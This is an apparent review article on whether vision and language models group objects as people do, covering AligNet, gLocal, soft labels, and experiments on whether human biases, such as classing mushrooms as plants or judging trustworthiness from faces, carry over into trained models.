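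Models also matched people more closely on furniture and containers than on animals and food, and more closely on typical members of a category than on unusual ones. Intuition and biology tend to conflict on unusual living things, such as coral and mushrooms. A high average score is therefore least informative about the items where human errors are most likely.

### Similar answers for different reasons

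A person and a network can pick the same odd one out for different reasons. Shown a lime, a lettuce and a hammer, both may pick the hammer, the person because the other two are foods and the network because they are green. If the objects are instead a lime, a red tomato and a green bottle, the person will pick the bottle and the network will pick the tomato.

Mahner and colleagues looked for such differences by fitting one embedding to people's choices and another to those of VGG-16, a network that classifies photographs. The human embedding had 68 dimensions and the network's had 70. Two experts labelled each dimension as mainly visual (such as round or green), mainly semantic (such as food or technology), a mixture, or unclear. Semantic dimensions clearly dominated in people, while VGG-16 and four other networks relied much more on visual and mixed ones. Many of VGG-16's dimensions looked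 human, but they matched human dimensions only approximately when the researchers compared them directly.

People seem to rely on appearance less than image classifiers do, but more than the two chatbots that Du and colleagues tested. In their study, people had dimensions for white, red, black and tubular things that had no counterpart in ChatGPT or Gemini. The chatbots had narrower semantic dimensions that people lacked, such as headwear, livestock and vegetables.

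Where models and people differ, neither is wrong, because there is no external criterion for whether a lime belongs with a lettuce or a bottle. The differences still affect what one can predict about errors, because a model that agrees with people on a different basis may stop agreeing on new items, including those that people get wrong.

*Aligning MLLMs with the Latent Structure of Human Cognition* (2026) lists the 66 dimensions that underlie people's similarity judgments. One is "feminine (stereotypical)", alongside others such as "metallic or artificial" and "food-related". People treat some objects as alike partly because they associate both with women, and a model that matched human choices perfectly would have to do the same. This would accurately describe how people think. But if a shop used the model to predict who buys which products, sales records would be the external criterion,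 and the stereotype could turn out to be a conceptual error.

### Do more accurate models become more like people?

If human concepts mostly follow the structure of the world, models should resemble people more as they become more accurate. Researchers have found that this resemblance increases with accuracy, decreases with it, or is barely related to it, depending on what they measured.

*Human Alignment of Neural Network Representations* (Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues, 2022) compared how often image networks agreed with people on odd-one-out choices from THINGS with the networks' accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test of naming the object in a photograph. The two were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.099. Changing a network's training data or training objective made a large difference to its agreement with people, but changing its size or architecture made hardly any. Among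 networks trained on images paired with text, the more accurate ones agreed with people less.

In large vision transformers, greater accuracy has gone with less similarity to people. *Do Vision Transformers See Like Humans?* (Hernández-Cámara, Jaén-Lorites and colleagues, 2025) drew on a public collection of over 50,000 such networks and found that they were less like people if they were larger, saw each training image more often, or were trained with stronger versions of the usual techniques for improving generalisation. But the human data were ratings of how badly blur, noise and other distortions had damaged 25 photographs. The result concerns early vision, and a network that differs from people in this way could still group animals and furniture exactly as they do.

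Language models show the opposite trend. In Studdiford and colleagues' set, models' similarity to people on object concepts correlated 0.74 with scores on the reasoning benchmark BIG-Bench Hard and 0.71 with MMLU. Part of this may come from how the researchers tested the models, since a model that can't follow instructions gives poor answers on both benchmarks and similarity tasks. Some of the less human-like models may just have been worse at answering questions. GPT-5.4's result also suggests that the trend may weaken among the top models, though that is only one model.

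Another weakness of comparing existing networks is that they differ in many ways at once. *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* (Chang Ortega, Le Lan and colleagues, 2026) kept the architecture, size and training data fixed and varied only the training objective. The networks learned to label pictures correctly, to model which pictures are probable regardless of label, or to do both, with a number α between 0 and 1 setting the mixture. On all six tests, which ranged from judging gloss to recognising distorted objects, the most human-like network was trained on a mixture, often with α around 0.5.

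In one of those six tests, Chang Ortega and colleagues measured error consistency on distorted photographs, and a mixed objective again came closest to people. But the networks differed in accuracy, which also affects error consistency and may explain part of the peak. The errors were mistakes in recognising an object, such as taking a dog for a cat, not mistakes about what kind of thing a dog is. We have reason not to assume that a better model makes fewer human errors, given this result and the depth networks that shared more of people's distortions as they became more accurate. But neither study tested the kind of conceptual errors that people make about plants or fungi.

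### Why models and people agree

The agreement these studies find has three main explanations. The world may have a structure that any good learner discovers, models may have learned human categories from data people made, or the researchers may have chosen items on which almost any two systems would agree. More than one of these can be true, but they have different implications for errors.

In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) give the boldest version of the first explanation. They argue that the embeddings of AI models are converging. As vision models and language models grow, they measure the distances between items in increasingly similar ways, although one kind learned from images and the other from text. Huh and colleagues suggest that both are approaching a shared statistical model of reality, which they named after Plato's idea of an ideal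 reality behind appearances. If this is right, agreement between models and people could come from both having learned about the same world, and that agreement should weaken where people are mistaken.

Critics have since found that much of the apparent convergence came from the way researchers measured it. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, identify two problems, both of which flatter large models. Longer embeddings raise many similarity scores even when the two sets of embeddings are unrelated. And researchers often compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match, so models with more layers have more chances of a high score by luck. (Shani and colleagues' use of each model's best layer raises a similar concern.)

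To correct for both, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the items in one model, so that its embedding of "dog" might be paired with the other model's embedding of "spoon". They did this many times, repeating the search for the best layers and recalculating the score each time. They counted only the part of the real score that exceeded these shuffled scores as similarity. After this correction, the convergence in measures of overall structure largely disappeared.

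Models continued to agree on which items are close neighbours, but not on how close they are. Gröger and colleagues call this weaker claim the Aristotelian representation hypothesis. To measure agreement about neighbours, the researchers list each item's *k* nearest neighbours in both models and calculate the share that appears on both lists. Whatever the size of the models, chance alone gives *k*/(*n* − 1) for *n* items, or 1 per cent for 10 neighbours among 1,001 items. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) notes that a model's performance is linked to its similarity to other models only on this overlap measure. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) and *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) also centre on the distinction between shared neighbours and shared distances.

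Even full convergence between models would not show that they had converged on the truth. Models trained on similar text and photographs could learn the same mistakes from them. Mushrooms and ferns also look more alike than mushrooms and dogs do, and they grow in similar places. A network could therefore learn to group mushrooms with ferns from unlabeled photographs alone, even though mushrooms are genetically closer to dogs.

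The second explanation, that models copy people, gets some support from the fact that a simple model, or a larger one early in its training, can reproduce human categories from text. Word2Vec's clusters matched them about as well as those of modern language models at their best layers. OLMo-7B, whose developers published copies from throughout its training, reached a score of about 0.45 within the first 100,000 of 557,000 steps. But text reflects both the world and its writers' ideas, so neither result separates the first two explanations. Studdiford and colleagues' finding on instruction tuning is more suggestive. In the three model families for which they had copies from several stages of training, likeness to people rose when developers trained the models on example answers and on preferences between answers, both of which people often supply. But the same training also makes models better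 at answering questions in the expected form, and there were few copies to compare.

The choice of test items strongly affects how human a model looks, whichever of the other explanations is right. The triplet "cat, dog, candelabra" has an obvious odd one out, but "knife, table, candelabra" does not, and any competent model will look human on a test full of triplets like the first. Muttenthaler and colleagues, who give both examples, also ran a reference test with triplets based on the broad classes of CIFAR-100, a standard image collection. A model's ImageNet accuracy predicted its performance on that test very well but barely predicted its agreement with people on THINGS. Agreement can be modest when every item comes from one domain. In the conference abstract *Human and machine perception of material similarities*, GPT-4o and people gave the same answer on 47 per cent of triplets of materials,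 compared with 33 per cent expected by chance.

To separate the explanations, researchers need items that people tend to classify differently from an external criterion. The closest example in these comparisons is a study of rocks, whose types geologists define. In *Vision-language models learn the geometry of human perceptual space*, Sanders, Dickson and colleagues (2025) had several models rate how alike the rocks looked in all 64,620 pairs of 360 photographs, and turned the ratings into an eight-dimensional map. They then used the map to predict how people in an earlier experiment had sorted 120 rocks into ten types, including the rocks those people got wrong.

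The prediction rests on a standard theory in which people compare a new item with remembered examples. The similarity of two rocks at distance *d* on the map is e^(−c·d), where *c* sets how fast similarity falls with distance. In a simplified case, *c* = 1 and the person remembers one example of each of two types, at distances 1 and 3 from the new rock. The similarities are then 0.37 and 0.05, so the person should choose the nearer type 0.37 / (0.37 + 0.05), or 88 per cent, of the time. If the nearer example belongs to the wrong type, the theory predicts a mistake.

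Maps made from GPT-4o's and Llama 4's similarity ratings predicted people's choices better than a map made from human ratings. Sanders and colleagues think the models supplied a cleaner version of human perception, which is plausible because most pairs had only one or two human ratings. The models' ratings were good enough to help predict human mistakes. But rocks of different types can look alike to any observer, so GPT-4o could rate two rocks as similar and still classify them as different types. Sanders and colleagues did not ask it to name the types, so it may not share the mistakes that its ratings helped to predict.

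## How models are trained to match human similarity judgments

Developers who want a model to group things as people do can change the labels it learns from, add a transformation on top of a finished network, or retrain the whole network. All three methods reward the model for giving the answers people gave, whether or not those answers are true. Suppose, using invented figures, that 70 per cent of people shown the mushroom from the opening example with a fern and a dog pick the dog as the odd one out, 20 per cent the fern and 10 per cent the mushroom. If the developers want the model for a task where lineage decides the answer, the fern is correct.

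### Labels that record disagreement

Most image classifiers learn from one label per picture. A soft label instead records the share of people who gave each answer. If 40 of 51 people call a blurry picture a cat and 11 call it a dog, the soft label is 0.78 for cat and 0.22 for dog. In *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust* (2019), Peterson, Battleday and colleagues collected soft labels for 10,000 pictures from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of tiny photographs in ten categories such as cat, frog and truck. Their dataset, CIFAR-10H, contains 511,400 answers from more than 2,500 online workers, about 51 per picture.

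A network learns from soft labels by minimising the cross-entropy:

−Σ p(c) · log q(c)

Here p(c) is the share of people who chose category c, and q(c) is the probability the network gives it. The sum is smallest when the network's probabilities equal the human shares. If the network gives "cat" a probability close to 1 for the blurry picture, the sum is much larger because 11 people saw a dog.

Peterson and colleagues trained eight types of network on soft labels and on ordinary ones. On other CIFAR-10 pictures, soft labels raised average accuracy from 83.5 to 84.5 per cent. On a harder test, where the network had to classify zebras as "horse" and gazelles as "deer", accuracy rose from 49.4 to 51.4 per cent. Soft labels had a larger effect on confidence, making the networks much less confident when they were wrong and only slightly less confident when they were right.

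Peterson and colleagues deliberately kept the minority answers, because a picture that some people take for a dog probably does look like one. But a soft label only partly helps with a conceptual error. Suppose the categories were plant, animal and fungus, and 60 per cent of people called a mushroom a plant. A majority label would train the network to treat the mushroom as certainly a plant, while a soft label would train it to give "plant" a probability of 0.6. That weakens the error but leaves "plant" as the network's best guess. The problem hardly arises for cats and trucks, since nearly everyone who sees one clearly names it correctly.

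### Moving a finished embedding

Soft labels need a fixed list of categories. Similarity judgments don't, and developers can use them without retraining the network. Muttenthaler, Linhardt and colleagues (2023), in *Improving neural network representations using human similarity judgments*, froze several networks and learned only a linear transformation of their embeddings. An image's embedding x becomes:

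x′ = Wx + b

W is a matrix (a table of numbers) that stretches, shrinks and mixes the dimensions of each image's embedding, and b shifts the embedding. W and b are the same for all images.

To fit them, the researchers turned similarities into predicted answers. If S is the similarity of two transformed embeddings, the predicted probability that a person keeps images i and j together and rejects k is:

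P(i,j) = e^S(i,j) / (e^S(i,j) + e^S(i,k) + e^S(j,k))

Suppose the similarity is 2 for mushroom and fern, 1 for mushroom and dog, and 0 for fern and dog. Then the probability of keeping the mushroom with the fern is 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72 + 1), or 0.67. The loss for each human answer is −log P, where P is the model's probability for the pair the person kept. The loss is 0.41 if the person rejected the dog and 1.41 if the person rejected the fern. Training lowers the average loss over millions of human answers to THINGS triplets, whether or not those answers are correct.

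The simplest version of this, which the researchers call the naive transform, damaged the networks. In a version of CLIP, a network trained on pictures paired with text, it raised agreement with people on THINGS from 46.7 to 60.1 per cent. But when they used the embedding to learn new categories from five examples each, average accuracy fell from 67.7 to 47.6 per cent. Only 12.2 per cent of test images kept the same nearest neighbour.

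Each THINGS triplet contains three objects drawn at random, so people's similarity judgments depend mostly on broad categories such as animals or food, and rarely on the differences between, say, dog breeds. A transformation trained only to predict those judgments can discard the finer distinctions.

Muttenthaler and colleagues therefore added two terms to the loss, and named the result the gLocal transform:

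(1 − α) · L_global + α · L_local + λ‖W − w̄I‖²

L_global is the loss on human answers, L_local penalises changes in which images lie close together, and α sets the balance between the two. The last term penalises W more the further it is from a uniform rescaling of the original embedding, where I is the identity matrix, which changes nothing, and w̄ is the average of W's diagonal entries. With these terms, 76.3 per cent of images kept their nearest neighbour, and accuracy with five examples rose to 69.9 per cent, above the original network's. Agreement with people was almost as high as under the naive transform.

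Training on people's actual answers seems to matter. When the researchers trained the transformation on answers that people had *not* given, the embedding either stayed the same or became much worse for other tasks. However, the method did not consistently help networks trained only on ImageNet, perhaps because their embeddings lack the concepts people use.

These safeguards probably do little to prevent the mushroom error. Putting fungi with plants is a mistake about broad categories, and the method replaces the network's arrangement of broad categories with the human one. The whole group of mushrooms could move towards the ferns while each mushroom's nearest neighbour was still another mushroom. Because W applies to every image, it could also move fungi that participants in the THINGS experiments never saw.

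### Training a teacher to answer like people

A transformation can only rearrange what is already in the embedding. Retraining the whole network could go further, but 1,854 pictures are too few. *Teaching AI to see the world more like we do* (Lampinen and Greff, 2025) reports that powerful vision models immediately overfit to such a small set and forget many of their earlier skills. *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels* likewise reports that networks fine-tuned directly on THINGS almost always became worse at learning ImageNet categories from a single example.

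In that work, researchers at Google DeepMind and several other institutions get around the shortage with a method called AligNet. They first train a "teacher" model to imitate human answers. The teacher then answers millions of new odd-one-out questions, and "student" networks learn from its answers. Training one model on another's answers is called distillation.

The teacher is SigLIP-So400m, a frozen image-and-text model with a linear transformation on top, much like the one above. The main difference is that this transformation is trained on probabilities instead of single choices. Most THINGS triplets were answered by only one person, so their answers don't show how much people would disagree. The researchers estimate this disagreement with a statistical model, VICE, which gives each object a position on a number of dimensions and a margin of uncertainty. VICE draws 50 sets of positions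 within those margins, calculates the probability of each answer for each set, and averages the results.

The teacher's loss compares VICE's probabilities, p, with the teacher's own, q:

L = (1/n) Σ Σ p · log(p/q) + λ‖W − w̄I‖²

The inner sum runs over the three possible answers to a triplet, and the outer sum runs over all n triplets. This first part is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two sets of probabilities match and grows as they differ more. For the mushroom triplet, if p is 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 and the teacher's q is 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the divergence is 0.085. The second part is the same penalty as in the gLocal transform. Training raised the teacher's agreement with people on THINGS from 44.2 to 61.7 per cent, where the noise ceiling is 66.7 per cent.

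One person's mistake has almost no effect at this step, because each THINGS object appears in about 7,600 answers on average and VICE has to find a position that fits all of them. The invented 70 per cent majority does have an effect, because the positions that best fit its answers put mushrooms near ferns. The teacher therefore learns the error along with everything else people agree on.

### From the teacher to new pictures

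The researchers next ran about 1.28 million ImageNet photographs through the teacher and sorted the embeddings into 500 clusters with k-means. They then generated ten million triplets, each with two pictures from one cluster and one from another, and recorded the teacher's probabilities for all three answers. No person judged these triplets. Students that learned from random triplets instead did consistently and substantially worse.

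A human error can spread to new images at this step. The teacher applies the rule it learned from familiar fungi to photographs of unfamiliar ones. If fungi and plants fall in the same cluster, many triplets will pair a mushroom with a plant and contrast them with something else, such as a dog.

With 500 clusters, mushrooms might well get their own cluster. Then no triplet would contain a mushroom, a fern and a dog, but the teacher's probabilities would still encode the error. For two mushrooms and a fern, the teacher might give 0.8 to the pair of mushrooms and 0.1 to each mixed pair. For two mushrooms and a dog, it might give 0.98 and 0.01. A student that reproduces both sets of numbers has to place the mushrooms closer to the fern than to the dog.

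In the last step, all of the student's weights can change. (Weights are the numbers that training adjusts.) The student minimises:

L_AligNet + λ‖θ₀ − θ‖²

L_AligNet is also a Kullback–Leibler divergence, between the teacher's probabilities and the student's. The second term grows with the square of each weight's change from θ₀, the student's original weights, to θ, its new ones. This keeps the new weights close to the originals and helps the student retain what it had already learned.

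The penalty moves each picture towards the place people would give it, whether or not that place is more accurate. In one of the students, an ordinary image classifier, lizards originally lay close to some plants and fruits because the pictures shared a colour, texture or background. After training, lizards lay close to other animals, which is correct by lineage. But if a student happened to place mushrooms nearer to animals than to ferns, which is also correct by lineage, training would push the mushrooms towards the ferns, because people would place them there.

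Any such error would also be passed on to every student. The researchers used seven students, which had originally learned from labels, from captions or from images alone. Their embeddings, which had little in common at first, were much more alike after training. If several of them then put a mushroom with the plants, their agreement would not be independent evidence, since they would all have learned this from the same teacher.

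### Closer to the majority than a person is

To test the students, the researchers collected a new set of human judgments called Levels. 473 people picked the odd one out from triplets of ImageNet pictures, and five people judged each triplet. Coarse triplets show three different categories, fine ones show three pictures from the same category, and boundary triplets show two from one category and one from another. The table shows how often the students picked the same image as the majority of people. The last column shows how often one person agreed with the majority of the other four.

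| Triplets | Students before | Students after | One person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coarse | 35.5–57.4% | 65.7–68.6% | 61.9% |
| Fine | 40.8–62.9% | 58.9–62.9% | 65.9% |
| Boundary | 70.4–93.7% | 93.1–94.2% | 89.2% |

The largest gains were on coarse triplets, as the researchers had predicted. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a large multimodal model from 2025, scored 61.3 per cent on these without being trained to match human similarity judgments, about the same as one person.

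A model can agree with people more than people agree with each other, because each person's answers include individual slips and quirks, and a model trained on pooled answers can leave most of these out. To simplify the mushroom example, suppose 70 per cent of people reject the dog and the other 30 per cent reject the fern. Among five randomly chosen people, the majority will reject the dog about 84 per cent of the time, so a model that always rejects the dog will match the majority that often. A sixth person would match it only 63 per cent of the time. The model scores higher even though, judged by lineage, it is wrong every time and the person is wrong 70 per cent of the time.

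The coarse scores therefore suggest that AligNet filters out individual noise and can leave shared bias in place. The researchers did not test this, and it is inferred from the figures and the method. As with any agreement score, an error the model shares with people raises its score. A small part of the gap may also come from the scoring, which compares models with the majority of five people and each person with the majority of four. On fine triplets, no student model scored as high as an individual person, so pooling answers isn't enough when the model has not learned what the majority would say. That may be because the THINGS answers contain little information about fine distinctions.

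Training also made the students more uncertain on the triplets that people took longer to answer. On coarse triplets, the correlation between the students' uncertainty and people's response times rose from between −0.01 and 0.18 to around 0.5. This could help developers find doubtful cases, since people are often slower when intuition and science conflict. But the uncertainty is about which answer people would give, so if nearly everyone quickly gives the same wrong answer, a well-trained student will also give that answer with high confidence.

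*Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels* states that "human judgment is full of flaws, intrinsic contradictions and discrepancies", and that perfect alignment with it may not always be desirable in a technical system. The paper leaves to future work the question of how to learn from human knowledge without copying its imperfections. A separate test is needed to find out whether a particular human bias carries over to the trained model.

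### Where the better performance comes from

AligNet also improved accuracy on most tasks that have objectively correct answers, which suggests that it taught the student networks more than popular opinion. When the networks were given one labelled example per category from ten collections of pictures, including types of birds and flowers, accuracy improved in 32 of 40 cases. On pictures of pets, one network's accuracy rose 2.7-fold. Accuracy also rose when the training and test pictures showed different members of a category, such as different breeds of dog. Every network improved, by up to 9.5 percentage points, on ImageNet-A, a set of natural photographs that models tend to misclassify and people find easier.

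Most of the improvement in one-shot learning came from learning from a strong teacher model, and the human judgments added the rest. As a control, the researchers trained other student models with the same method and teacher, but without first fitting the teacher to human answers. These students also became much better at learning from one example. Students whose teacher had been fitted to human answers did better still, by a small but statistically reliable margin.

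The human answers made a much larger difference to agreement with people. Students of the unfitted teacher matched the majority on 49.4 to 58.8 per cent of coarse triplets, compared with 65.7 to 68.6 per cent for students of the fitted one. The researchers also asked 49 people about the pairs of pictures on which the two versions of one network disagreed most. All 49 agreed more with the version that had learned from human answers.

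This control is close to the two-copy experiment that could establish error transfer, but the researchers used it to compare agreement and accuracy, not conceptual errors. Someone could test for the mushroom error by giving both versions triplets of fungi, plants and animals and scoring the answers by lineage.

A network trained from random weights on only the generated triplets agreed with people on THINGS almost as often as the pretrained students did. But on one-shot ImageNet recognition it reached only about 27 per cent, compared with 56 per cent for a SigLIP network of the same size. This suggests that the triplets were enough to teach human-like broad groupings from scratch, but not much of the detail a useful vision model needs.

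Human-like broad categories may also make a model easier for people to interpret, even when those categories are wrong. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026) compared vision models with people on THINGS, on Levels and on a third set of finer visual judgments. It suggests that features that follow the high-level categories of human perception help more than matching people on fine visual detail. A model that puts mushrooms with plants could therefore be easier to understand for users who do the same.

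### Whose judgments, and in what context

All the human judgment in AligNet's students comes from the 12,340 people who answered the THINGS questions online. The Levels participants, who supplied only test data, were fluent English speakers aged 18 to 50, recruited through the website Prolific. The researchers acknowledge that judgments may differ systematically between individuals and cultures. If they do, a group missing from both sets of participants could judge similarity differently without lowering any of the scores.

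How participants understood the task also matters. Under the instructions for Levels, they could choose by different criteria, such as what the objects were or how they looked. Nobody asked them to judge by evolutionary descent, so grouping a mushroom with a fern because both grow in the woods was a valid answer.

Even one person's answer changes with the context. Mahner and colleagues calculate a single similarity for each pair by averaging over many third images, so the result combines contexts in which people would have judged the pair differently.

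*Context Sensitivity Improves Human-Machine Visual Alignment* (Born, Neuhäuser and colleagues, 2026) presents a model that takes context into account. In one example, the three pictures show a dog, a canoe and a horse pulling a cart. A model without context picks the dog as the odd one out, because the other two pictures show vehicles. When the context is a picture of a deer, people pick the canoe, because the other two show animals.

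Their model calculates similarity as:

S(i,j | c) = xᵢᵀ A(c) xⱼ

The xs are embeddings, and A(c) is a matrix, computed from the context image c, that makes some features count more and others less. In a simplified case with two features, animal and vehicle, the dog is (1, 0), the canoe is (0, 1) and the horse and cart is (0.6, 0.8). Without context, the cart's similarity to the dog is 0.6 and to the canoe is 0.8, so the dog is the odd one out. If the context image, a deer, doubles the weight of "animal" and halves that of "vehicle", the similarities become 1.2 and 0.4, and the canoe is the odd one out.

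Born and colleagues tested this on three networks, each in its original form and after AligNet training. The table shows how often each version predicted the human choice. The middle column is for networks that had an extra transformation fitted to the new task but received no information about context.

| Network | As it was | Fitted, no context | Fitted, with context |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, original | 53.6% | 59.0% | 65.7% |
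| DINOv2, after AligNet | 57.7% | 59.8% | 68.7% |
| SigLIP, original | 47.1% | 58.2% | 68.2% |
| SigLIP, after AligNet | 57.1% | 59.5% | 68.5% |
| ViT, original | 38.6% | 46.0% | 53.9% |
| ViT, after AligNet | 57.9% | 58.5% | 67.2% |

Context added about 7 to 10 percentage points, including for networks already trained with AligNet. Part of this gain may come from how the researchers built the test. Participants had seen a central picture surrounded by eight others and chosen the two most like it. Born and colleagues converted each trial into odd-one-out triplets, each containing the two chosen pictures and one unchosen picture, which they counted as the odd one out. This assumes the two chosen pictures are more like each other than like the third, which participants were never asked to judge. It also makes the "right" answer depend on the central picture, so a model given that picture has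 a built-in advantage.

A model whose similarity judgments change with context could place mushrooms with vegetables for a cook and with animals for a biologist, whereas a fixed embedding has to use one compromise for both. But if the model is trained on human answers, it will learn what people say in each context. If most people still group mushrooms with ferns when the context is biology, the model will too.

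## Experiments on whether human biases carry over in training

The way AligNet works gives good reason to expect that a model trained on human answers will put mushrooms with plants, but only an experiment can show whether it does. A convincing experiment on error transfer would have four features:

1. an external criterion by which the human answers are wrong
2. a comparison of the same model before and after it learns from human data
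3. a control model that learns from scrambled human data, where each picture comes with the answers people gave about some other picture
4. a larger effect when the model learns from more human data.

Without the criterion, researchers can show only that a model became more like people. They also need the "before" measurement to tell a new error from one that arose without human judgments, as many of the depth networks' errors did.

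The scrambled control matters because any extra training changes a model. Suppose errors about fungi rise from 40 to 55 per cent after training on human answers, and to 52 per cent after training on scrambled ones. Then only 3 points of the 15-point increase depend on what people said about fungi. However, scrambling breaks the link between items and answers but keeps any overall habit, such as calling too many things plants. A model trained on scrambled labels can learn that habit too, and subtracting the control's errors would then hide the bias.

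Oh and Gobet (2026), in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, provide a good design for testing the effect of the amount of data. They trained language models on a sixteenth, an eighth, a quarter, a half and all of Psych-101, a collection of 10.7 million choices that over 60,000 people made in 160 psychology experiments. Each larger set contained the smaller ones and every set covered all 160 experiments, so the amount of data changed but the range of tasks did not. Their largest model predicted people's choices better with each doubling, but the gains shrank, with their measure of prediction error falling by 0.016, 0.013, 0.009 and then 0.008. Experiments looking for a human error that grows with the data should therefore include very small amounts, because the last doubling may change little.

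To check what the models relied on, Oh and Gobet also replaced the content of the tasks and the feedback with placeholders but left in each person's earlier choices. The models lost 75.7 per cent of what they had learned, so they were not just continuing each person's pattern of choices. But the score counts every choice, right or wrong, and a model can improve it by predicting people's correct answers better. The study therefore doesn't show that mistakes carried over.

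### A network trained on where people look

The experiment that comes closest to the full list is about attention. Knights (2026), in *Cognitive Alignment At No Cost*, trained ViT-B/16, a vision transformer from Google, to attend to the parts of a picture that people look at. The human data came from SALICON, which covers 10,000 training and 5,000 test photographs of everyday scenes. SALICON approximates eye fixations from people's mouse movements, so it is noisier than eye tracking.

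A vision transformer divides a picture into patches and gives some patches more weight than others. Combining these weights across all layers gives a map of the parts that most influence the network's final summary of the picture. Knights trained the network to minimise:

L = L_distill + λ · L_KL

L_KL measures how far the network's map is from the human one. L_distill penalises changes to the final summary, which the network's classifier uses to name the object. Knights set λ to 1, so both terms counted equally. It trained only the attention weights, which make up about a third of the network.

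A control network went through the same training with the human maps shuffled among the pictures. It might learn to look at a street in the way people had looked at a kitchen. Knights then measured three biases in the original network, the control, the tuned network and people:

| Measure | Original | Shuffled control | Tuned | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference for people and animals over inanimate objects | 0.021 | 0.025 | 0.029 | 0.077 |
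| Preference for small objects over large ones | −0.007 | −0.0004 | 0.009 | 0.030 |
| Spread of attention, in bits (lower is more concentrated) | 15.42 | 15.41 | 15.38 | 14.99 |

The first two rows compare attention density, the attention a region gets relative to its area. The preference for animate regions rose by 0.008 with training. The gap to people was 0.056, so training closed about a seventh of it. In the control, the preference rose half as much, so at most about a fourteenth of the gap seems to depend on where people looked in each picture. People tend to look at the middle of a picture, and shuffling preserves that habit. This could explain part of the control's rise if photographers tend to put people and animals in the middle.

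Even the remaining difference of 0.004 is uncertain. Knights reports that the tuned network gave significantly more attention to animate regions than the control did, but this test didn't measure the preference for animate regions over inanimate ones. From the original network to the tuned one, density rose from 0.33 to 0.36 on animate regions and from 0.30 to 0.33 on inanimate ones. Tuning mostly increased attention to objects of both kinds relative to the background.

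The result for object size is clearer. The original network attended slightly more to large objects, whereas people attend more to small ones. After tuning, the network also attended more to small objects, which closed about 43 per cent of the gap. In the control, the preference for large objects disappeared but did not reverse.

Knights considers the objection that the network only absorbed the pattern in the human maps. It replies that the training objective didn't include animals or size, and that absorption alone can't easily explain a reversal. This reply isn't very persuasive, because the maps contain people's preference for small objects, so a network that copied them well enough would show the reversal too. But the objection matters little for error transfer, because a bias that a model absorbs from human data has carried over whether or not anything deeper changed.

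Accuracy held on standard photographs, distorted photographs and a harder set with unusual viewpoints and backgrounds. The results were between 89 and 243 times more likely if accuracy had stayed the same than if it had changed. The training objective made this stability likely, since it penalised changes to the summary that the classifier uses. It also gave the network little chance to develop a false idea about categories, because training shifted its attention while keeping its classifications nearly fixed.

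Unchanged accuracy would not rule out human-like errors, because a model can keep the same accuracy while its mistakes move to the items that people get wrong. *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026) compares 45 vision models with people on visual grouping (seeing separate elements as belonging together). In 37 per cent of pairs of models, the more accurate model made errors that matched people's less closely.

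An equivalent procedure failed on ResNet-50, a convolutional network. The correlation between its attention and people's fell from 0.39 to 0.11, and its accuracy dropped from 80.3 to 68.7 per cent. Knights suggests that transformers can learn human attention more safely because training can adjust their attention weights separately. That is plausible, but Knights also had to change the attention measure, the value of λ and the set of trainable weights for ResNet-50, and tested only one network of each type.

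These are biases of attention. Someone who looks at the dog before the sofa has no false belief about either, so the human preference isn't an error by the standard used here. Knights also dropped every picture containing a potted plant, reasoning that plants are alive but not animate in the sense that matters for attention. That was reasonable for measuring attention, but it removed the objects that could have linked the result to people's mistakes about what is alive.

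### First impressions of faces

Trustworthiness is different, because researchers can compare how trustworthy a person looks with how that person behaves. Peterson, Uddenberg and colleagues (2022), in *Deep models of superficial face judgments*, collected 1,020,000 ratings of about 1,000 computer-generated faces. The ratings covered 34 attributes, such as age, intelligence and trustworthiness, and at least 30 people rated each face on each attribute. The program that generated the faces represents each one by 512 numbers, z₁ to z₅₁₂. For each attribute, the researchers fitted a weighted sum of these numbers to the average rating y:

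y = w₀ + w₁z₁ + … + w₅₁₂z₅₁₂

On faces left out of the fitting, the model explained between 50 and almost 80 per cent of the variation in average ratings for most attributes. For many attributes, it came close to the noise ceiling, estimated from how well random halves of the raters agreed. The model improved as the number of faces increased from 100 to 1,000 and, for most attributes, as the number of ratings per face increased from 5 to 30. Like the Psych-101 curve, these results measure how well the model fits people's answers.

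The researchers also ran the model in reverse, adding a multiple of an attribute's weights to a face's numbers to produce a face that people should rate higher on that attribute. Raising "smart" sometimes added glasses. They tested such changes in 20 experiments with about 1,000 new participants. Ratings moved in the intended direction in all but one, so the model had learned people's impressions well enough to produce them. In the exception, the researchers had altered photographs of real people to look more familiar.

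Those impressions are poor guides to character. Foo, Sutherland and colleagues combined earlier studies in *Accuracy in Facial Trustworthiness Impressions* (2022) and found a correlation of 0.14 between how trustworthy people look and how trustworthy they are. Appearance therefore explains about 2 per cent of the variation in trustworthiness. When they instead measured how accurate individual perceivers are, the correlation was 0.27. They conclude that accuracy this modest is "unlikely to be of practical utility".

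*Can people detect the trustworthiness of strangers based on their facial appearance?* (Jaeger, Oud and colleagues, 2022) found no accuracy in these judgments. In the first experiment, 131 students at the University of Zurich saw photographs of 31 earlier participants and decided whether to send each of them 10 Swiss francs. The experimenters tripled any money sent, and the person in the photograph had already decided how much of the 30 francs to return. The average amount returned measured actual trustworthiness. The students' decisions were unrelated to it, as were the predictions of 266 other students in a second experiment. Both groups earned more if they judged correctly, so lack of effort is an unlikely explanation.

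The two papers differ on whether faces reveal a little or nothing. Jaeger and colleagues point out that many earlier studies used the same set of photographs, and some deliberately chose the photographs people had previously judged most accurately. Either way, the link is too weak to use in decisions about people.

A model can predict people's impressions of trustworthiness very well and still be nearly useless for predicting how trustworthy someone is. Suppose a model explains 70 per cent of the variation in trustworthiness ratings, so its scores correlate 0.84 with them, and the ratings correlate 0.14 with real trustworthiness. If the model has no other information about character, its scores will correlate 0.84 × 0.14 = 0.12 with real trustworthiness and explain about 1.4 per cent of the variation in it.

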